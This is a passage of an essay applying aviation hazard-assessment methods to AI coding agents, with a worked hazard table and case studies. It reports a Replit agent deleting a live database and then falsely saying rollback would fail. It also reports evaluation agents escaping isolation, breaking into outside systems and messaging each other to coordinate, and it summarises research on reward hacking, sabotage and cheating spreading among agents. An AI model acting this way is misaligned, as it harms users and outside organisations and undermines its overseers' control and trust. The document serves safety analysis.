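The aerospace comparison is a good argument against claiming that a model is safe for everything. It gives less support to delaying all assessment until a use is declared, because the FAA can authorise a shared avionics platform before anyone has chosen an aircraft for it. The closest match to what Khlaaf wants may be SORA, a method that rates each drone operation.

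### What a declared use leaves out

Severity is much easier to judge when each use is assessed separately. The Codex team rated the hazard of buggy code 2B for all uses together, which is too strict for a student's exercise and too lenient for software that controls an infusion pump. In the exercise, the worst result is a minor error, so the rating would be around 4B and a manager could accept it. In the pump software, the same bug could kill a patient, and a rating of 1B would stop the project.

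Later work has mostly taken the same direction. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) classifies each engineering use of a language model by how autonomously it acts and how much damage a mistake could do, and treats risk as something that "emerges from its use context and integration depth". A tool that summarises documents is at a lower level than one that generates requirements. *AI-GRACE* (2026) proposes a risk register for each use of an AI agent, covering attacks and cases where the agent reasons badly or picks the wrong tool.

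But some harm can occur before anyone declares a use. To score Codex on HumanEval, OpenAI had to run the programs the model wrote. Chen and colleagues considered this a security risk, so they built an isolated environment to stop the programs from altering the host computer or reaching the network. Codex had no customers yet. A developer could sensibly treat its own testing as a use and assess that too, especially for agents that run commands themselves. But to decide how strong the isolation needs to be, the developer would need some idea of what the model can do, and so would return to the capability evaluation that Khlaaf and colleagues started with.

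Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into this kind of assessment. Khlaaf wants assessors to ask how a system could escape its intended limits, so the team behind a coding assistant should consider users who want malware. However, the team may not recognise their requests. Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs, but it easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a directory. Both ransomware and ordinary backup tools need such code. An attacker can also choose the product with the weakest safeguards, so a careful assessment of one product gives little protection if another offers access to the same model.

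Some effects are also too small to notice in a single use. Chen and colleagues asked Codex 100 times to import a machine learning package. It suggested TensorFlow six times and PyTorch, a similar package, three times. Accepting either suggestion does not harm an individual programmer. But if millions of programmers followed the same suggestions, a few packages could dominate, and a flaw in one of them would affect a lot of software. Analysts who assessed each use separately could correctly rate the choice of package as negligible and still miss this combined effect.

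*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) offers a compromise. Assessors first examine the model without reference to any domain, looking for problems such as harmful content, susceptibility to manipulation and potentially dangerous capabilities. They then test it in a particular application to measure the risk those problems pose there. The first stage produces a measure of "severity" that describes how bad the model's behaviour is, whereas severity in an aircraft FHA describes what happens to the people on board.

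This division of work would suit the hazards of Codex fairly well. The developer is best placed to find out whether a model copies bugs or can write parts of ransomware, because it can test the model once for everyone and may be able to retrain it. The maker of an infusion pump is best placed to work out what a copied bug would do to a patient, but it can't do this properly unless the developer publishes what it found. The developer also has to assess the ransomware risk itself, because the pump maker's customers are unlikely to be the people who ask the model for ransomware.

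## Agentic coding treated as an intended function

A developer planning a model for agentic coding can start its share of this work before training, because it knows what job it wants the model to do. It can declare that job as an intended function and carry out an FHA on it. It may not matter much that nobody would understand the model's inner workings. The FAA observes that a system can be very complex while its possible malfunctions are easy to predict. Its example is software that warns of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The software's possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

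No developer appears to have published an assessment of this kind for a coding agent. The one below is an original illustration with hypothetical classes and numbers.

### Five functions and an assumed use

A coding agent's work divides fairly naturally into five functions: interpreting the request, editing code, running commands, verifying the results and reporting to the user. As with the S18's brakes, each function can be lost, malfunction or operate without a command.

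Interpretation is the hardest to assess, because a malfunction is a departure from what the user meant. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that ordinary language is expressive but imprecise. If a user asks an agent to "clean up the customer table", the agent could remove duplicate entries or delete old customers, and only the user knows which of these would be a malfunction. An analyst can still write the row in the hazard assessment, but testing for the malfunction would require requests from users who had written down beforehand what they wanted.

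The severity of a failure also depends on where the agent works. Suppliers of shared avionics computers deal with this by designing for an assumed use, and a model developer could do the same. Here the assumed user is a programmer at an ordinary company. The agent can edit code there and run commands on a computer that may reach the internet and a live database, but none of the company's software controls anything that could injure someone.

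Aviation's severity classes refer to safety margins, overworked crews and injured passengers, so they need a substitute. This one asks who suffers and whether anyone can undo the damage:

| Severity class | Effect of the agent's failure |
|---|---|
| No safety effect | The user loses some time |
| Minor | The user can undo the damage with ordinary tools |
| Major | A live service stops or gives wrong results for a while, or people have to restore lost data |
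| Hazardous | People permanently lose data or privacy, outsiders suffer an intrusion into their systems, or a few people come to serious harm |
| Catastrophic | Several people die |

Putting a lost database in the same class as serious injuries is a value judgement, and someone else could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. (The US Department of Defense makes a similar judgement when it groups a loss of $1 million with permanent partial disability.)

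### The assessment

The table combines some losses of function that have the same effect. It has no separate row for running unrequested tests, because running a test means running a command.

| Function | What goes wrong | Phase of work | Effect | Severity class | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret, edit | Loss: no plan or no code | Planning, editing | The user does the work another way | No safety effect | None |
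| Interpret | Malfunction: a plausible but wrong reading of the request | Planning | All later work serves the wrong aim | Major | Show the user the planned changes before making any that are hard to undo |
| Interpret | Uncommanded: the agent starts work when the user only asked a question | Planning | Unexpected but reversible changes | Minor | Offer a mode that allows planning only |
| Edit | Malfunction: a fault that passes the tests | Editing; effects appear after release | A live service gives wrong results | Major | Use a reviewer and tests that don't depend on the same model |
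| Edit | Uncommanded: changes to files outside the task | Editing | Another program breaks until the user restores the files | Minor | Work on a separate copy with a full history |
| Run commands | Loss: the agent stops halfway through a change to a live system | Release | The service is down until someone repairs it | Major | Make every change either finish or reverse itself |
| Run commands | Malfunction or uncommanded: the agent deletes live data | Any phase with live access | Permanent loss if no backup works | Hazardous | Give the agent no write access to live data; keep backups out of its reach |
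| Run commands | Uncommanded: the agent acts on systems outside the task | Any phase, including the developer's own tests | Intrusion or damage at other organisations | Hazardous | Enforce network limits outside the model and check them before every run |
| Verify, report | Loss: no test results or no account of the work | Checking, handover | The user has to check everything | Minor | Treat untested work as unfinished |
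| Verify | Malfunction: the agent gets a passing result without doing the work | Checking | Faulty code goes live with evidence that it works | Major | Keep tests and scoring where the agent cannot read or change them |
| Report | Malfunction: a false account of what happened or what the user can undo | Handover | The user misses the chance to repair the damage | Major | Take the record from logs that the agent cannot write to |
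| Report | Uncommanded: the agent publishes information or sends it to the wrong people | Any phase | Private data becomes public | Hazardous | Restrict messages to listed recipients |

The severity of a failure depends on the phase of work, just as the severity of a brake failure depends on whether the aircraft has passed V1, the takeoff decision speed. A delete command that is harmless on a practice database during editing is hazardous on the live database after release.

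No row is classified as catastrophic, but only because of the assumed use. If the model wrote code for an infusion pump, the pump's maker would have to reclassify "a fault that passes the tests".

Most of the derived requirements apply to ordinary software around the model, such as permissions, backups and logs. This is probably a strength, because the hazardous rows would require DAL B and aviation's draft standard for machine learning stops at level C. Engineers already know how to build a permission system to a high standard, and they can test one without understanding the model.

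### What replaces the flight hour

For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent of the flight hour is probably the task, which runs from the user's request to the final report and, like a flight, has recognisable phases. Working hours are a less suitable unit because one agent may do in a minute what another does in an hour. Tasks aren't uniform either, and may take anywhere from minutes to days.

Suppose a developer expects users to give its model a million tasks a day for 400 days, or 4 × 10⁸ tasks. If the developer copied aviation's hazardous limit as 10⁻⁷ per task, it would accept about 40 hazardous events. The FAA also defines its limits in words, by which a hazardous condition may occur only "a few times" in the life of all the aircraft of a type. For the fleet in the earlier example, which flew 10⁸ hours, the limits allowed about 10 hazardous events and 1,000 major ones. Allowing the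 same numbers here gives limits of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per task for hazardous events and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for major ones.

Now suppose the agent tries to delete data without being asked in 1 task out of 100,000, has write access to live data in 1 task out of 50, and works for a customer whose backup fails 1 time in 100:

- Deletions of live data: 10⁻⁵ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per task, or about 80 in all. Most customers can restore the data, so the major limit applies, and the agent meets it.
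- Permanent losses: 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per task, or about 0.8 in all. This meets the hazardous limit.

The multiplication assumes that the three conditions are independent, which is doubtful. Customers who give an agent full access to live data may well be less likely to keep backups. If half of these customers have no working backup, permanent losses rise to 10⁻⁷ per task, or about 40 in all, and the agent does not meet the safety requirement.

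Averaging can also make the result look better than it should. When a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, the FAA wants the limit met in those phases rather than on average over the whole flight. By that rule, the limits would apply only to the tasks with live access. In those tasks the agent deletes data at a rate of 10⁻⁵, four times the major limit, although it meets the limit when the harmless tasks are included.

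The developer would still have to find out whether 10⁻⁵ was right. Showing with 95% confidence that unrequested deletions are rarer than that takes about 300,000 representative tasks without one. A developer can simulate that many tasks much more easily than an aircraft maker can make that many test flights. Making the tasks representative is harder, because they have to include the muddled instructions and badly organized databases that real customers have.

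### The programmer as a safeguard

The obvious protection against most of these failures is a programmer who reviews the agent's work. Aviation accepts the crew as a safeguard, though not in place of sound design. The FAA says that before relying on the crew, a manufacturer should verify that the system gives the expected warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time.

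A review at the end of a task cannot stop a command that has already run. Companies can make the agent ask for approval before each command, but a user who is asked 200 times a day will probably start approving without reading. The FAA also addresses this problem by not letting manufacturers count on actions that create an excessive workload.

Warnings about a coding agent's failures are less reliable than warnings in a cockpit. When checking the crew's response, manufacturers may assume that the indicators work, apart from any that the failure disables. With a coding agent, the user often learns about a problem from a summary written by the model that caused it, so a single flaw could produce both the damage and a falsely reassuring summary. This is why the table requires logs that the agent cannot write to.

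Human review is also hard to include in the calculation. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error, so its approach does not support multiplying the failure rate by 0.1 because a programmer catches nine dangerous commands out of ten. Its credit for the crew is closer to all or nothing. If people can recognise the problem and the workload is reasonable, the analysis may treat their response as successful. A developer that gave its users full credit would repeat Boeing's assumption about pilots and MCAS. The cautious choice is to give review no credit in the hazardous rows and treat anything it catches as additional safety.

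### The deletion of a live database

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the customer, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, which is supposed to stop all changes to live systems. The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

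Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the live database, and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to NDTV, he said in the same post that the platform had backups a customer could restore with one click.

The row on deleting live data would have covered this event, and meeting its requirement would probably have prevented it. SaaStr blames the deletion mainly on development and live use sharing one database, which the customer had not realised. Lemkin had also given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

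An analyst using the row on false reports would have predicted the agent's incorrect statement about the rollback. Lemkin relied on the agent's account at first, and told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged it. If he had never checked, a recoverable loss could have become permanent. An analyst should therefore consider the two rows together, as the FAA does with a failure and the loss of its warning.

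Replit has since adopted much the same requirements. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, its agent cannot modify a live database, and customers can restore one to an earlier point in time. But if the agent deletes a column or table from the development database, that change carries over to the live one when the user publishes the software. The user now approves the change by publishing, so the protection depends partly on how closely they check it first.

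### Agents that reached outside systems

The incidents of 2026 came from security evaluations, in which a developer asks a model to break into practice targets to find out how capable it is. The agents used the same functions as in ordinary coding jobs: planning, writing programs, running commands and checking the results.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got around controls in July that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

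Two rows apply, because the agents acted on systems outside the task and tried to get a passing result without doing the work. OpenAI considers attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident. Many of the agents already had the right answer but continued the intrusion for days because they had wrongly concluded that the scoring program required more.

The table has no row for other parts of the incident. Agents working on separate tasks found a way to leave one another messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. The table covers one agent at a time, and the calculation treats each task as a separate trial. Both simplifications fail when a method found in one task spreads to the rest. The table also treats requests as coming from users, but in one case an agent paused over whether to touch an outside company's systems, and another agent sent it a go-ahead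 and a six-minute deadline.

The first row of the table is too lenient. It rates "no plan or no code" as harmless and sets no requirement. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they put in more effort. An agent that won't accept a harmless failure can therefore cause a hazardous one. The row needs a requirement that the agent be able to stop and report that it has not succeeded, and that training not punish it too heavily for doing so.

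OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all. That rate of about 4 runs in 100,000 would be a poor estimate for ordinary coding, because Anthropic had asked the models to attack something, and four of the six runs came from the same evaluation.

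Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the access open. The row on systems outside the task describes what happened, though it is less clear that the models malfunctioned, since they had been asked to attack. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. An FHA can still cover them, because the FAA asks analysts to consider how a normally working system behaves under abnormal external conditions. An open connection that everyone believes is closed is one such condition.

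It was also a hidden failure, since the earliest incidents date from April and Anthropic found them in late July. The FAA accepts several ways of limiting hidden failures, and one is to show that they cannot persist for more than one flight. For an evaluation, that would mean testing the isolation before every run, as the table requires. Anthropic lists validation of all internet access and real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by September the company had added real-time monitoring, hardened its isolated environments and tightened its controls on training.

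*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case of unauthorised access in September, and *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported another disclosure in October. Axios noted that Meta has described similar behaviour by its own models. An unreleased OpenAI model also left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026). An assessment that included the row on unrequested publishing would have identified that hazard in advance.

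These matches are weaker evidence than they look because the table was written after the events. A fairer test is what an analyst could have written in early 2025. The procedure leads almost automatically to "Runs commands that nobody asked for", and the analyst could easily have added deleted data and effects on outside systems. However, nothing in the procedure would have led the analyst to include messages between agents on separate tasks.

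An analyst who copied aviation closely might also have left out the developer's own testing. The FAA applies its rule to ground operations only while an aircraft is in service, not during shop maintenance or storage. An aircraft in a hangar can't do much harm to people elsewhere, but an AI model under test can, as the 2026 incidents show. If the table had existed, staff might also have known how to interpret the early signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know what those messages signified.

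### Harm when every function works

Suppose a man asks a coding agent for a program that secretly records everything his wife types. The agent interprets the request correctly, writes sound code, tests it and reports the result honestly. All five functions worked, so none of the twelve rows covers this case. Improving the model to meet the derived requirements could increase the harm by making the program more reliable.

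Dividing "respond to the user's request" into five narrower functions therefore leaves the same gap as the broader entry. Aviation defines failure against the intended function and excludes intentional acts, so this case falls outside the method for both reasons.

Correct performance can cause harm even when the user has no bad intentions. A charity might ask for a program that collects the addresses of community groups from their websites, and the program might send so many requests that some small sites go offline. An analyst could stretch "a wrong reading of the request" to include this case, since the charity would have objected if it had known, but not the husband's case, because he got exactly what he wanted.

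The FAA's checks for intrinsic hazards and for interference between systems cover some harm from normal operation. But an aircraft has a known set of equipment, while a coding agent's programs can affect anyone with a computer.

A defender of the method could answer that the mistake lies in the requirement, and the FAA recognises a wrong requirement as a possible cause of a failure condition. "Do whatever the user asks" is arguably such a requirement, and the developer could correct it by declaring a sixth function.

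### Refusal as a declared function

The sixth function would be to refuse requests that would cause serious harm. Once the developer has declared it, an analyst can treat it like the others:

| What goes wrong | Effect | Severity class | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: the agent carries out a harmful request | Anything from a nuisance to many deaths | Up to catastrophic | Add checks outside the model; limit access to the most dangerous abilities |
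| Malfunction: the agent refuses only after doing part of the work | The user keeps the harmful part, or a live system is left half changed | Up to catastrophic | Assess the request before starting; make partial work reversible |
| Uncommanded: the agent refuses a legitimate request | A security team cannot get help with a weakness | Minor or major | Measure wrong refusals as well as missed ones |

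This is an improvement because helping the husband now counts as a failure, so someone has to classify it, test for it and decide what to do about it. The assessment also covers deliberate misuse, which aviation leaves out. The table includes the harm from refusing too much as well. Axios reported OpenAI's argument that models with advanced security skills can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and defenders would lose that help if a model refused too much.

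But the severity column has the same problem as it did for "respond to the user's request", because one row covers everything from a rude prank to an attack on a hospital. To rate these harms separately, the developer needs a list of harmful requests, which is about as open-ended as the list of things people might do with code. Many requests are also ambiguous, because the same program could help a parent supervise a small child's computer or a husband spy on his wife.

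The unit of exposure works even less well for refusal. Suppose an agent wrongly complies with 1 harmful request in 1,000. That rate would be useful if harmful requests arrived at random, but an attacker can keep trying. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can also split a harmful program into parts that each look innocent, so the agent might never receive a request it ought to refuse.

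Developers also sometimes reduce refusal on purpose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals of security-related requests for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the monitoring and filters that the company adds for customers. Both developers had a sensible reason, since they wanted to measure what the models could do. But if refusal is a declared function, the assessment has to specify what protects people while it is reduced. These evaluations relied on isolation, which failed. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

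One part of refusal, declining to act on systems that the user has no authority over, is much easier to define. A company can list the systems that belong to a task, and a tester can place others within the agent's reach and count how often the agent touches them. The three Claude models in the 2026 incidents differed on roughly this point. The oldest continued after recognising that its target was real. Another noticed signs that it was on the open internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest stopped by itself, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Six runs are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic is cautious about inferring one.

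That narrower function would have applied to the charity's program, which overloaded websites outside the task. It would not stop the husband if he asked for a program to install on a computer he owned. To refuse him, the agent would have to judge what he meant to do with it.

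## What a model trained for coding can do besides coding

A coding agent can write spyware because spyware takes ordinary programming skill. Training a model for coding also gives it abilities and habits that nobody thought to declare, so the worked table left them out even with refusal added. Aviation rules require anything a product contains beyond its intended function to be harmless.

### The third Overarching Property

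Engineers call this rule innocuity. It is one of three "Overarching Properties", which a working group that grew out of FAA workshops wrote as a short, general basis for approving software, hardware or whole systems. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, published the definitions at NASA, and Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, repeat them. Slightly simplified, they are:

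- Intent: the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what its stakeholders need.
- Correctness: the product does what the record says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact.

An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, so innocuity can only be as good as that assessment. If the analysts never considered spyware, a model's ability to write it would not compromise the assessment. The working group partly guarded against this with a constraint that the assessment must address the whole product, including parts that no requirement calls for.

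Software that no longer serves a purpose can be dangerous. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight in 1996, software that aligned the guidance units before launch kept running after lift-off, as it had on the Ariane 4, although it had no purpose in flight on the new rocket. A number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it, both guidance units shut down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute into the flight. The definition of dead code in NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* includes code like this, which runs although nothing uses the result.

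Daw and Holloway also mention a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors established innocuity, but they could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were. Innocuity was probably easier to establish because the monitor's output is a reading about a battery. The situation is nearly reversed for a frontier coding model, whose developer can collect plenty of evidence that it writes working code but has very little evidence about everything else it might write.

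### Looking for code that nobody asked for

Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, engineers look for surplus code by running tests based on the requirements and noting which lines are never executed. NASA's software handbook lists four possible explanations for such lines and calls for action on each. The right-hand column below is this report's own attempt to find equivalents in a coding model.

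| Code that the tests never reached | Rough equivalent in a coding model |
|---|---|
| Essential, but no requirement mentions it | Refusing to write malware, before anyone declared it as a function |
| Belongs to a requirement that nobody tested | Writing in an obscure programming language |
| Extraneous or dead: no requirement calls for it and the software doesn't need it | Detailed knowledge of poisons |
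| Deactivated: present, but switched off in this configuration | Attack skills behind a filter |

DO-178C has developers remove extraneous code. They may keep deactivated code if they can show that nothing will switch it on by accident.

Neither remedy transfers easily to a neural network. The search fails because a single test already exercises the whole network. The wording of innocuity also fails if read literally. It covers any "part" of the product that the record does not require, and a developer could argue that every weight contributes something to coding, so the model has no surplus part and passes. That result would be absurd for a model that can also explain how to culture a pathogen. For a model, innocuity has to apply to what the system does, so the analyst needs some idea of what the system can do.

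### Hacking as a by-product of programming

The best-documented ability besides coding is breaking into software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at this. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for it, and that the ability came from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy".

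An attacker needs to find a weakness and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, was fairly good at finding weaknesses but very poor at exploiting them. Starting from weaknesses it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program and had a complete exploit the next morning.

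The model looked for security vulnerabilities by following the same steps as a programmer repairing a bug, in much the same order. Carlini and colleagues gave it a program's source code and a request that amounted to "find a security vulnerability". It read the code, guessed where a fault might be, ran the program to check, added debugging output and tried again. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

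Outside testers agree that Mythos Preview has this ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found it a step up from earlier models and saw it carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to and given access. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and called the model a major advance in exploit development. The testers could not check how Anthropic had trained the model, so the only support for the explanation is Anthropic's word. The explanation also means less than it may seem to, because a model that has read much of the public internet has presumably read a good deal about exploits, whether or not anyone trained it to write them.

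Developers sometimes aim for part of this ability. According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI says it trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model with unusually tight controls and delayed full access for developers. An analyst could enter "find vulnerabilities" in the first column for that model. The analyst for Mythos Preview would have found no such entry in the training plan and would have had to think of it some other way.

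Anthropic later provided a better test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8 before it. The results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compare both with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
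| Open-source programs: entry points where the model found a weakness | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: entry points where it took complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks in several stages: share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The Firefox test leaves out the browser's outer layers of protection, so the 131 exploits would not necessarily let an attacker take over someone's computer. Even so, the count rose sixfold from one model to the next while the developer was trying not to teach the skill. An analyst who left exploit writing out of the hazard assessment because the training plan had no security tasks would have made a serious mistake.

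The ability can also appear in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or safety filters to finish a task. An unfinished version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, which nobody had asked it to do. Such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses, and Anthropic did not think they indicated any aim beyond the user's task.

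### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Training on code can also change how a model behaves on other subjects. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models, meaning they trained them a little further, on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained no opinions or life advice. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to coding, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the researchers judged about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers misaligned, and none of the original GPT-4o's. Some of the misaligned answers recommended harmful acts, and some said that AI should enslave humans.

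The researchers then changed the training examples to find out what caused the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that secure code did not produce it, and neither did insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The second result is more informative because the code was still insecure and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly add a vulnerability to a user's program.

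Training on narrow subjects other than coding can have the same effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

There are good reasons to interpret these experiments cautiously. The researchers chose uniformly bad examples, and a developer checking its data might notice 6,000 of them. The effect varied a lot by model and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but even the worst-affected models answered most questions normally. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. But a developer has to notice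 the problem before correcting it, and a test suite for a coding model might not include questions about ruling the world.

Anthropic looked for the effect under conditions closer to its real training. A model rewarded for passing tests can sometimes earn the reward by cheating, for instance by making the test program report success regardless of what the code does. This is called reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing such cheats, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats would work.

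The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing a check. It cooperated with malicious users and gave misleading accounts of its own goals. When asked to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in about 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks, which are the kind of work a coding agent does.

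Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable was a surprisingly effective remedy. The model still cheated, but it mostly did not misbehave elsewhere. This fits Betley and colleagues' result with the educational examples. The main limitation is that the researchers supplied the documents and chose vulnerable tasks, so the study doesn't show how often such misbehavior arises when nobody is trying to produce it.

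A failure in one row of a hazard assessment can cause failures in rows that look unrelated. The worked table rated "gets a passing result without doing the work" as major because faulty code would go live, which is the right effect to consider for one task in service. But if the same failure goes unnoticed and is rewarded during training, its effects could include sabotage and false reports, and in principle anything else the model does.

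### Cheating learned from other agents

Agents can also pick up unwanted behaviour from one another after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

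Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the shared file was still empty and agents could not have got a cheat from a teammate, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. A product team could easily write such a sentence without thinking of it as a safety matter.

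Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they arrived early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is more mixed. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file:

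| Before the second problem | Cheated on the second problem |
|---|---|
| Same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| Same conversation, after seeing an empty file | 32% |
| Fresh agent, with notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% |
| Fresh agent, with notes from an agent that had seen an empty file | 32% |
| Agents in networks of 256, where cheating had spread on the first problem | 0 of 3,055 |

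The cheating habit persisted within a conversation, nearly vanished when a new agent took over, and did not carry over at all in the large networks. The new tasks were also programming problems with a faulty test, so moving to them was a much smaller step than going from insecure code to remarks about enslaving humanity. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

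Not every model was susceptible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid suggests that differences in training may be part of the reason, but tested only one Anthropic model.

The weights did not change in these experiments. A developer could test gpt-5.6-luna alone, find a cheating rate of 7%, and release it into a team where the rate is 94%. An aircraft part can also behave differently once installed, which is why the Overarching Properties require correctness in the integrated system or something representative of it. For an agent, the integrated system includes whatever the other agents have written, which may change daily.

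### Making a model narrower

If extra abilities are the problem, a developer could try to train a model without them. There is some evidence that this can work.

Anthropic scores Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5 on its index of general capability, a difference well within the margins of error. If hacking ability rose only with general ability, the two should have been about equally good at it. Yet Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits in 52% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88%. The models were level at finding weaknesses, which good programmers need to do anyway, so the gap was in exploiting them, which programmers rarely need to do. Leaving security tasks out of Opus 5's training may therefore have kept some of this ability down. However, this wasn't a controlled comparison. The models differ in other ways, and Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits either.

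Anthropic has also tried to reduce the ability directly. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Opus 4.7.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment, in biology. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering documents on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. This worked far less well than it did on models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

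This is evidence that a model's abilities can be at least partly separated. A developer that wants a coding model has little need to teach it virology, and could probably filter much of that material out of the training data with modest drawbacks. Filtering would then serve roughly the same purpose as removing extraneous code from an avionics program.

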